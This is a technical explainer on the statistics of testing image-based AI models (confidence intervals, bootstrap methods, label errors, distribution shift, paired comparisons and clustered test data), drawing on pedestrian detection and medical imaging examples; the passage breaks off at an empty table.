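# Sampling variability and noise in evaluating image-based AI under distribution shift

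## What a test score is meant to estimate

An image-based AI system takes a photograph, scan or video frame and returns a judgement about what it shows. Developers test the system on a finite set of images for which people have already recorded the right answers, then use the score to predict how well it will do on new images. The prediction can be wrong by chance, because another set of images gathered in the same way would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians call this sampling variability. The prediction can also be wrong because the mix of images in use differs from the mix in the test, which is called distribution shift. Standard statistical methods quantify sampling variability under assumptions about how the test images were collected, and images from roads and hospitals often violate those assumptions.

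Suppose a company wants to put a pedestrian detector into its cars. It collects 2,000 road images, pays people to draw a box around every pedestrian, and runs the detector on all of them. An image counts as correct if the detector marks every pedestrian in it and nothing else. The detector gets 1,900 images right, so its score is 95%.

The 2,000 labelled images are the test set. What the company cares about is a much larger collection: all the images that the cameras will deliver once the cars are on the road, with each kind of scene in the proportion in which it will occur. This is the target population. Write cᵢ = 1 if the detector is correct on test image i, and cᵢ = 0 if it is not. The score is then

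Â = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

and the quantity it is meant to estimate is A, the probability that the detector is correct on an image drawn at random from the target population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make the same separation in terms of errors. Their "empirical error" is an average over the test set, and their "expected error" is what one would find with an infinite number of data points from the same source.

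Somebody has to decide what the target population is. Safety engineers begin with an operational design domain, which describes the system and the environment it is supposed to work in. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that claims about safety hold only inside that domain. But the domain doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. Two cities can both lie within it and differ in how much of the driving happens at night, and then A differs between them too. The same problem arises in medicine. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction models, defines one quantity for use in the population where developers built the model and another for use somewhere else. Similarly, a test on the streets of Munich can be used to estimate performance in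 Munich or in Naples, and these are different quantities even though the images and the score are the same.

Researchers usually grade detectors by average precision, which averages over all the confidence thresholds at which a detector might report a box. A car's detector runs at one threshold, and average precision does not directly give the miss rate there. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes most work on detection in bad weather for this limitation. A test score can also estimate the performance of either one trained model or a training method, whose results vary with the training data and the random seed. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) draw this distinction in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. The cars will carry one trained model, so A is a property of that model.

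### Three things called noise

Two photographs of the same motionless street, taken with the same camera, have slightly different pixel values because the number of photons reaching the sensor varies randomly and the electronics add their own fluctuations. This pixel noise can make a detector find a pedestrian in one photograph and miss her in the next. If the test images have the same kind and amount of noise as the images in use, the noise is part of what makes some images harder than others, and its effect averages out over many images. If the cameras in the cars are noisier than the test camera, the test score misestimates performance on the road, and averaging over more test images does not remove that error.

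"Noise" can also mean errors in the labels, which are common. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of road images, with many annotators per box. The original labels held 896 pedestrians. Under strict criteria, 206 more were missing or badly placed, and under loose criteria, 862 were, which gives the labels a miss rate of between 18% and 49%. Much of that range comes from disagreement about how small a figure should count and how sure the annotators must be.

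Label errors do not cancel out, even when they fall at random. If 4% of test images are mislabelled and a correct answer on each is marked wrong, a detector that is right 95% of the time will score about 0.95 × 0.96, or 91%, however large the test set. Real label errors can push a score either way. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 7,481 KITTI training images and raised the number of marked objects from 39,597 to 63,348. On the same images, the average precision of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the old labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. The average precision of Grounding DINO, which can look for any object described in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects missing from the old labels. The order of the two detectors reversed, although rankings across the study's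 four datasets stayed largely stable.

The fall to 27.3 reflects both real omissions in the old labels and a changed rule about what counts as an object, so it is not a measure of carelessness in the old labels. The new labels include objects in regions that the KITTI annotators had deliberately set aside as "don't care". If one counts only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed, the number of missing labels drops from 22,710 to 961.

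Finally, the score depends on which images happened to end up in the test set. If the company had sent its camera car out on Tuesday instead of Monday, it would have 2,000 different images and perhaps 1,888 correct answers. The score would vary in this way even if every pixel and label were perfect. Sampling error is the difference between the score on the finite test set and the accuracy on the whole distribution behind it, and confidence intervals describe this error.

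### Uncertainty about one prediction

A detector usually attaches a confidence to each box, say 0.7. This number applies to one image and is easily confused with uncertainty about A. Under the standard interpretation for medical models, given in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), a patient's predicted risk is the probability of the event among patients with the same inputs. Similarly, for a pedestrian detector, a confidence of 0.7 should mean that seven in ten boxes of this sort contain a pedestrian, but this has to be checked by measurement.

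In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) trace a good deal of confusion in machine learning to this point. They argue that a model's uncertainty follows from its own predicted probabilities, whereas measuring its performance requires a comparison with something outside the model, and that earlier work has wrongly tied the two together. A detector can, for example, be confident and wrong. Testing it on another 10,000 images would give the company a better estimate of A, but its confidence on tonight's blurred figure at the kerb would stay at 0.7. Likewise, an interval of 94% to 96% for the accuracy does not describe the next image, on which the detector will be either right or wrong.

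### Bias and variance

Let D be the detector's accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test images came, its distribution-wise accuracy. The total error of the score then splits into two parts:

Â − A = (Â − D) + (D − A).

The first bracket is the sampling error. It changes from one test set to the next and, if the labels are correct and the images are drawn at random, averages to zero over many test sets. Its variance is the variance of the score. The second bracket is a bias, which is the same for every test set the company could collect in this way. (Systematic label errors would add a further fixed amount.) Over repeated test sets, the average squared error of the score equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

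For n independent images, the variance of the score is 1/n times the variance for a single image, but the bias does not depend on n. Suppose the company photographed only by day, when the detector is right on 95% of images, and 30% of the driving will happen at night, when it is right on 80%. Then A = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5%, and the daytime test has a bias of 4.5 percentage points. With 2,000 images, the standard error (the standard deviation of the score over repeated test sets) is about half a point, and the typical total error (the root of the average squared error) is 4.53 points. With 200,000 images, the standard error falls to a twentieth of a point, but the typical total error falls only to 4.50 points, because the larger test still measures only daytime accuracy.

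### Five conditions between the score and the road

The step from "95% on the test set" to "about 95% in our cars" is an argument with premises. For a detector that nobody alters after the test, five are enough:

1. The test images come from the distribution that the cars will meet. This fails if the camera crew went out only on dry summer days.
2. The images are independent draws. This fails if the 2,000 images are frames from twenty drives, so that one awkward crossing turns up a hundred times.
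3. The labels are right. This fails if annotators overlook small or half-hidden pedestrians.
4. The developers fixed the model without using the test set. This fails if they tried forty versions and kept the one with the best score on these very images.
5. Nobody chooses inputs by looking at the model. This fails if someone finds a pattern that the detector overlooks and prints it on a jacket.

When all five hold, every cᵢ is an independent draw that equals 1 with probability A. The score then equals A on average and, by the law of large numbers, converges to A as the test set grows. This result requires no knowledge of how the detector works.

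If the images are not independent, the score is still right on average, but its variance is usually larger than the standard formula gives, so the company will trust the score too much. If any of the other four conditions fails, the score is biased. Neither problem is necessarily visible in the score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for inferring expected error from test error: test data independent of the model, an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sample, and a large enough sample. Their list is shorter because they define expected error over the distribution that produced the test data, including its labels, and treat inference to another setting as a separate step. The list of five omits sample size because it affects only how close the score is likely to be to the quantity it estimates. They stress that such conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary.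 For example, some reuse of a test set is harmless, and assumptions weaker than independence can suffice for data that arrive in sequence.

A more troubling problem, which Hodge and colleagues point out, is that the i.i.d. assumption cannot be tested directly. A developer can find particular violations, such as many frames from one drive, but cannot establish by inspecting the 2,000 images that they represent next year's traffic. Hodge and colleagues observe that developers often still assume that training, test and operational data all come from one distribution, which the field calls the closed-world assumption.

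Use of the test set during development is easier to prevent. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied competitions on the Kaggle platform in which entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one test set, while a second, used only once, decided the final ranking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in an evaluation programme announced in July 2026, which gives developers no access to the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping test data secret in this way protects the fourth condition but not the first.

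### Kinds of distribution shift

The first condition can fail in several ways, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three of them. Let x be an image and y its correct label, and let p be the distribution in the test and q the distribution in deployment.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes (q(x) ≠ p(x)), but the right answer for any given image stays the same (q(y | x) = p(y | x)). The standard road example is a detector trained by day and used at night. Hodge and colleagues give the further examples of rain or fog heavier than anyone planned for and cameras that have begun to blur. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared a driving detector's output on clear, foggy, rainy and night-time scenes and found it least stable at night. The change can also be subtle. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) reports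 that detectors carry over poorly between EuroCity Persons and CityPersons, two sets of European street images with very similar camera positions, resolution and geography.

In prior probability shift, or label shift, the class frequencies change, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of images within each class stays the same, q(x | y) = p(x | y). Suppose the detector is right on 98% of empty streets and 85% of streets with people in them. If one test image in ten shows a pedestrian, its accuracy is 96.7%. Outside a school at four in the afternoon, where half the images show one, its accuracy falls to 91.5%, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged.

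In concept shift, the relation between image and label changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, a car maker may decide to label a person standing on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, when its old rules labelled the rider as a vehicle. A prediction of "vehicle" for the same image would then be counted as an error, although it was correct under the old rules.

The distinction matters in practice because *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) finds that changes in images or in class frequencies can often be partly corrected, whereas the usual corrections lose their guarantee when the relation of image to label changes. One such correction, reweighting, requires the company's test set to contain some night images, which it can then count as 30% of the total to recover the true 90.5% on average. Reweighting images that carry the old labels can't show how well the detector performs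 under the new rule for scooters. Real shifts tend to be mixtures, as when nightfall darkens the images and also leaves fewer people on the pavements.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

Even without distribution shift, a test score can estimate two different quantities. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of test items, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. They wrote for evaluators of language models and tried their methods on 22 models, using three sets of questions.

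The same data give a wider interval for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because other questions could have been drawn from the same population. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the document, points out. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

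The distinction also applies to images, with one change. A language model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so even its benchmark accuracy is uncertain. A detector with fixed weights normally gives the same boxes for the same stored image every time, so its benchmark accuracy is simply its score, 95%. The only uncertainty is how accurate it would be on images other than these 2,000. Generalized accuracy covers only similar images, which makes it the counterpart of D. If the company tested the detector on daytime images, nighttime images are not similar, and even a valid interval for generalized accuracy does not cover them.

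## Sampling error and confidence intervals for a test score

Suppose the company begins with a smaller test, and the pedestrian detector gets 950 of 1,000 images right. If the images are independent draws, this one test set is enough to estimate how much the score would vary between test sets.

Let p be the detector's distribution-wise accuracy, written D above, and let p̂ be its score, here 0.95. The result on image i, cᵢ, equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of cᵢ² is also p, and the variance of cᵢ is p − p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers in n images has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the score and divides the variance by n². The variance of the score is therefore p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

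SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The company doesn't know p, so it uses the score, 0.95, in its place. This gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points. Because the formula divides by the square root of n, halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

The standard error is easy to confuse with the standard deviation of the results across images. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. For the detector, the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05), or 0.22, however many images the company tests. With 1,000 images, that is about 32 times the standard error. When authors print a "±" after a score without saying which of the two they mean, the reader cannot tell how precise the score is.

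### Intervals for a proportion

In a large test, the score approximately follows a normal distribution around p, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of p in 95% of tests. The Wald interval turns this around and extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the score:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 950 of 1,000, this gives an interval of 93.6% to 96.4%. The 95% describes the method rather than this one interval, which either contains p or doesn't. If the company repeated the whole test many times with new images, about 95% of the intervals would contain p.

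The Wald interval is unreliable when a model makes few or no errors, because its standard error is estimated from the score itself. If the detector gets 20 of 20 images right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 images cannot prove that the detector is perfect.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate value of p would imply. It contains every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

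|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and the two roots are the limits of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 950 of 1,000, the limits are 93.5% and 96.2%, slightly lower than Wald's. For 20 of 20, they are 83.9% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal approximation and works from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of correct answers. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which a result as bad, or worse, would have that probability. With 20 of 20 the lower limit solves p²⁰ = 0.025, so it is 83.2%. In other words, a detector that fails on one image in six would still get all twenty right about once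 in forty tests. (The same reasoning applies to very large tests without a single failure, which matter for claims about rare accidents.)

| Method | 950 of 1,000 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 93.6–96.4% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 93.5–96.2% | 83.9–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 93.5–96.3% | 83.2–100% |

Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage when the images are independent. Its coverage is usually higher than that, so its intervals are slightly wider than necessary. For 1,000 images and a score of 95%, the three methods give nearly the same interval.

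### The bootstrap

A method that needs no formula for the standard error is the bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it. For the detector, it goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 test images, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images will turn up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Compute the detector's score on this resampled set.
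3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 9,999.
4. Sort the 9,999 scores and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

These two values, here about 93.6% and 96.3%, are the limits of the percentile bootstrap interval. The detector doesn't have to run again, because the bootstrap only resamples existing results. André and colleagues report that this takes a few seconds for common scores on ordinary test sets.

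Two variants use the same resampled scores differently. The basic bootstrap assumes that the resampled scores differ from the original score in the same way that the original score differs from the true score, so it reflects the percentile limits around the original score. For the detector, this changes the limits from 93.6% and 96.3% to 93.7% and 96.4%. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap moves the percentile cut-offs away from 2.5% and 97.5%. It corrects for bias using the share of resampled scores at or below the original score, and for skewness, which it estimates by leaving out one image at a time and recomputing the score.

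The bootstrap doesn't help with the 20 images. All 20 answers were correct, so every resample contains only correct answers and the bootstrap interval is also 100% to 100%.

### Scores that are not proportions

A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tumour in a scan. Researchers usually grade it by its overlap with an expert's outline. If P is the set of pixels that the model marks and R the set that the expert marks, then

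Dice = 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|) and intersection over union = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|.

Segmentation overlap scores such as Dice lie between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical outlines). Because an image can score 0.83, the average over a test set isn't a proportion of successes, and the binomial variance formula p(1 − p)/n no longer holds. For a score x between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so the variance across images is at most m(1 − m), where m is the mean. The binomial formula would therefore usually overstate the uncertainty. At a mean of 0.8, it implies a standard deviation of 0.4 across images, but the median standard deviation in the Dice results collected by André and colleagues was 0.22.

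The usual remedy is to estimate the standard deviation s from the images and compute the t interval, m ± t·s/√n, where t is a little above 1.96 for small samples. With 62 scans and s = 0.22, the interval extends 0.056 to either side of the mean. Counting every pixel as a separate trial would be a bad mistake, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

Average precision depends on how the model ranks all its detections across the test set by confidence, so it is not an average of per-image values. One can estimate its sampling error with a bootstrap, resampling whole images along with all their boxes and recomputing the average precision each time.

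### How the methods perform on medical images

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is useful only if its intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Checking this requires knowing the true value, which nobody does in practice, so André and colleagues used simulation. They took the published results of 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks and another 19 models on 12 classification tasks, for a total of 456 model-task combinations. The images included brain, liver and pancreas scans, X-rays, ultrasound and photographs of skin and retina.

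For each combination, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the observed results, which were the scores of individual images for segmentation and the model's raw outputs for classification. They chose this approach because standard families of distributions mostly fitted the real results badly. They then treated the fitted distribution as the population, so that they knew its true mean Dice or accuracy. They drew 10,000 artificial test sets from it at each of several sizes, which ranged from 10 to 250 for most scores and up to 5,000 for a few. They computed a confidence interval from each test set and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

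They found that the number of images needed varies enormously depending on which score is used. The table gives their typical figures for the percentile bootstrap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Surface distance is the average gap between the model's outline and the expert's.

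| Score | Images for coverage of at least 92.5% | Images for an interval 0.05 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | about 25 | about 250 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| AUC | about 25 | more than 1,000 |
| Mean surface distance | about 75 | not comparable (measured in length) |

A confidence interval 0.1 wide required about 50 images in segmentation and 250 in classification, probably because a classification is only right or wrong, while an overlap score summarises thousands of pixels. The Wald formula also gives about 250 images for a model that is about 80% accurate, but 73 for one that is 95% accurate. Surface distances need more images for reliable coverage because a few very poor outlines heavily skew their distribution. Across the segmentation scores, skewness accounted for about 48% of the differences in how fast coverage approached 95%.

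The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable of the bootstrap methods. The basic bootstrap nearly always had the worst coverage, because its intervals sit slightly off the true value. In one comparison, a shift of only 0.003 reduced coverage by two points. BCa was excellent for the mean, especially with small samples and skewed scores, but it failed badly for the median, where its coverage fell as the samples grew. Its skewness correction is calculated by leaving out one image at a time, which can move the median to only two or three neighbouring values. The correction is therefore based on almost no information and is sometimes undefined. BCa is nevertheless the default in SciPy, a software library that many researchers use for bootstrapping.

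The exception was average precision computed class by class and then averaged. Its percentile and BCa intervals approached 95% coverage very slowly, and the basic bootstrap did better. André and colleagues suspect an upward bias in the usual estimate of average precision, but they note that this would not explain why the problem disappears when all classes are pooled. They did not study object detection, so these results may not carry over to the average precision of a pedestrian detector.

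With 10 images, formula-based confidence intervals had better coverage than bootstrap intervals. For mean Dice, coverage was 92.5% for the t interval and 88% to 89% for the bootstraps. For accuracy, it was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for the BCa bootstrap. The advantage was typically negligible beyond about 25 images.

The bootstrap can do much worse than in the typical case. On a set of skin images in which 98.2% belong to one class, seven models had an accuracy of about 98%. With 50 test images, the percentile bootstrap's 95% interval for their accuracy contained the true value in only 57% to 69% of samples. The cause is the same as in the twenty-image example. A model that is right 98.2% of the time gets all 50 images right with probability 0.982⁵⁰, or 40%, and the bootstrap interval then contains only the value 100%. Wilson's interval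 would contain the true accuracy in about 94% of all samples of 50 images. For a model that rarely fails, the Wilson interval is therefore a much better choice than the bootstrap, even with well over 25 images.

André and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for any score between 0 and 1, at any sample size, provided the images are independent. The interval is m ± 1.358/√n, or 4.3 points either side for 1,000 images, compared with 1.4 for the Wald interval. In their segmentation tasks, it was typically over three times as wide as the t interval. That is a lot of extra width for a guarantee when simpler methods already have good coverage.

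The simulation's fitted distributions only approximate the real populations, although fitting them in other ways barely changed the conclusions. The simulation also draws every artificial image independently, whereas real test sets often contain several images of the same patient.

Few researchers seem to choose among these methods, because few report intervals. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half did not assess variability at all, and only one gave confidence intervals.

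In draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies seeking approval for AI-enabled devices report confidence intervals. André and colleagues write that the FDA requires them, but the document they cite is a draft that makes recommendations, according to Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. The agency published it on 7 January 2025 and plans to finalise it. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026.

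### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose a second detector gets 940 of the same 1,000 images right. Its Wald interval, 92.5% to 95.5%, overlaps the first detector's a good deal, but the test may still separate the two because both detectors saw the same images. Most images are easy for both or hard for both, and only those that exactly one detector gets right help show which is better.

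Let b be the number of images that only the first detector gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. Each toss adds +1 or −1 to the difference b − c and has variance 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(b + c). This leads to the statistic

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

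which is the basis of McNemar's test. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur in about 5% of tests of equally good detectors. The same two scores can lead to quite different conclusions:

| | Disagreements split 30 to 20 | Disagreements split 12 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 920 | 938 |
| Only the first right | 30 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 20 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 48 |
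| z | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The lead of ten images could easily be luck in the first case, but it probably isn't in the second. With as few as 14 disagreements, it is safer to compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 has a probability of 1.3%, and one at least as lopsided as 30 to 20 has a probability of 20%. Readers can't distinguish these cases using the scores alone, which is a good reason to publish the results for each image.

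For Dice scores, one can compute a t interval for the mean per-image difference between the two models. A permutation test also works, and André and colleagues used one to compare interval methods across their benchmark results. If there is no real difference between the models, swapping their scores on an image only flips the sign of their difference on that image. The test therefore flips the signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the one observed.

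Published comparisons rarely meet this standard. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test. The typical margin was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice, and the typical test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

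The researchers then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the top-ranked method was actually no better than the second. The estimate exceeded 5% for 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. This alone doesn't discredit the papers' claims, since a claim with a 10% chance of being false is still probably true. But the estimate exceeded 30% for 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers, which is more worrying.

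Christodoulou and colleagues had no image-by-image results for these papers, so they assumed how often two models are right on the same images, using typical values from other data (a private collection, in the case of classification). Their overall findings held when they assumed stronger or weaker agreement between the models. A lead of 0.01 in accuracy can easily arise by chance on a small test set. If two models disagree on 10% of 500 images, there are 50 disagreements, and a one-point lead is a lead of five images. Then z = 5/√50 = 0.7, which leaves roughly a 24% chance that the higher-scoring model is not better, if neither model was favoured beforehand. With 4,000 images, the same lead gives z = 40/√400 = 2, and the chance drops to about 2%. Christodoulou and colleagues similarly concluded from simulations that a lead of 0.01 calls for a test set at least eight times the typical 500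 images.

Testing many models makes a false finding more likely. If the company compares twenty new detectors with its current one, and none is any different, twenty independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of showing at least one difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty must meet a 0.25% threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of findings that are false. André and colleagues applied it to the roughly 3,000 tests behind their claims.

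A corrected test doesn't remove the upward bias in the winner's score. If forty detectors were all 95% accurate and made their errors independently, the best of them would score about 96.5% on 1,000 images. Real detectors tend to fail on the same images, which makes the bias smaller, but the company should still test the winner again on new images.

### Wrong labels in the test set

None of these intervals covers errors in the labels, which move the score and the interval together. Take a task with two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and a model that is right on 98% of images. Suppose that 3% of the labels are flipped at random. The model's answer agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

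0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.1%.

With 100,000 images, the Wald interval runs from 95.0% to 95.3%. It is very narrow and nowhere near 98%.

If the flips are random and the company knows their rate e, it can recover the accuracy as (score − e)/(1 − 2e), which here gives 98% again. Random flips also leave the order of two models unchanged on average and shrink the gap between them by only 6%. These results are less reliable for real label errors, because annotators and models often have trouble with the same images.

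The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose 50,000 validation images have labels from 2012. Several groups rechecked those labels in 2020 and 2021. The early audits produced very different results, partly because they used different rules for photographs that show several things. Their estimates of the share of images that deserve more than one label ranged from 11% to 22%.

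Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a more thorough relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven annotators, gave them suggestions from several AI models, and had them draw a box around every object that stands out at first glance. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of images show objects of several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the same group had put the last figure at about 5%.

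Even the error rate of the labels is uncertain. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% according to the new labels, excluding images about which the annotators were unsure, and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Guo found a much lower error rate, 0.8%, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

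The wrong labels are concentrated among the images that models fail. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were clear model failures, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Building a harder test from the failures of current models therefore risks collecting many wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct answer on the official list.

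Correcting the labels helped some models far more than others. On images that show at least one valid class, Volkov and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that also takes text, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. EVA-02's lead shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7, although part of the change comes from a more lenient rule that accepts any object in the picture.

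The published breakdown suggests that EVA-02's score stayed almost the same after the labels were corrected because its gains and losses nearly cancelled. On the 4,150 images whose old label was wrong, EVA-02 predicted a class that was really there about 1,400 times, and all of these answers had counted as errors under the old labels. It must therefore have lost nearly as many points elsewhere, which could only happen where it had repeated the old wrong label. This means it reproduced the annotators' mistakes on about a third of these images, probably because it had learned similar mistakes in training.

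Automatic tools can help find label errors in road images, but Penquitt and colleagues rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI and report that up to 66% of the errors went undetected. They also warn that careless annotators may introduce more errors than they remove when correcting labels.

A developer short of time might recheck only the images that the model appears to have got wrong. This biases the score upwards, because it corrects answers wrongly marked as errors but misses those marked correct only because they match a wrong label. Rechecking only EVA-02's apparent errors would have raised its accuracy to at least 94.2%, compared with 91.4% after the full relabelling.

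## Test images that are not independent

Every confidence interval in the previous section assumes that the test images are independent draws from one distribution. Two images are independent in this sense if knowing that the detector was right on one does not change the probability that it was right on the other. A detector with accuracy p then gets both right with probability p².

Whether test images are independent depends on the population. Suppose a company picks 100 frames at random from one rainy drive. The frames are independent draws from that drive, but not from all the driving its cars will do. A miss on one frame suggests the drive is difficult, so a miss on the next frame is more likely.

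### Some hard cases

Successive video frames are the clearest example of test images that are not independent. In *Pack and Detect*, Kumar, Ravindran and Raghunathan (2018) examined the validation set of ImageNet VID, a collection of short videos for testing object detectors. The set contains 555 videos and 176,126 frames. The areas an object covers in consecutive frames have an average intersection over union of 94.4%, so a dog that the detector misses in one frame is usually in almost the same place in the next.

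X-rays of one patient show the same ribs and often the same implant, even if they were taken months apart. Pedestrians in one image stand in the same glare. Pedestrians in the same image therefore should not be counted as separate trials, and sometimes images should not be either, as with X-rays of one patient. For this reason, *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which asks models several questions about each road scene, computes its intervals by resampling whole scenes rather than individual questions.

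Sometimes nobody can tell which test images share a source. Many small images may come from one wafer, the silicon disc that carries the chips, and one badly focused exposure would affect them all. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used 4,591 public electron-microscope images that have no record of the wafer, production lot or specimen. Yang and Wang state that their guarantee assumes independent images and that they cannot check this.

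The assumption could easily decide whether their system meets their limit on failures. The system restores degraded images and sends some of them on without human review. In the one training run that met their criteria, a defect detector found less than a quarter of the defect's pixels in 14 of 158 such images. The exact 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is 13.5%, under their limit of 15%. If the 158 images were really 79 pairs of near-identical crops, there would in effect be 7 failures in 79, and the bound would be about 16%, over the limit.

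Datasets built from web images or merged collections can contain the same picture under different file names. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of models that outline polyps in colonoscopy images, reports that 55 of the 60 images in one of its test sets also appear in another. Copies within a test set form a cluster, like frames of one video. Test images that duplicate training images are instead likely to make the score too high, because the model was trained on them.

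### The design effect

Suppose the test set consists of k clusters, such as drives, with m images each, so that n = km. Each result cᵢ has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the within-cluster correlation, the correlation between the results on two images from the same cluster, and let different clusters be independent. The number of correct answers in one cluster then has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

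m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·r·p(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p)·[1 + (m − 1)r].

Adding up the k clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the score:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. The standard error is multiplied by its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies Kish's result to classifiers. In its example, a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give the same standard error.

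The correlation r is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If the detector's true accuracy varies from drive to drive with standard deviation τ, then r = τ²/[p(1 − p)]. For a detector that is right 95% of the time, an r of 0.1 means that τ is about 7 percentage points, and an r of 0.3 means that it is about 12.

Videos in the ImageNet VID validation set average 317 frames. The table shows what different values of r would imply for a detector that gets 90% of the frames right.

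| r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
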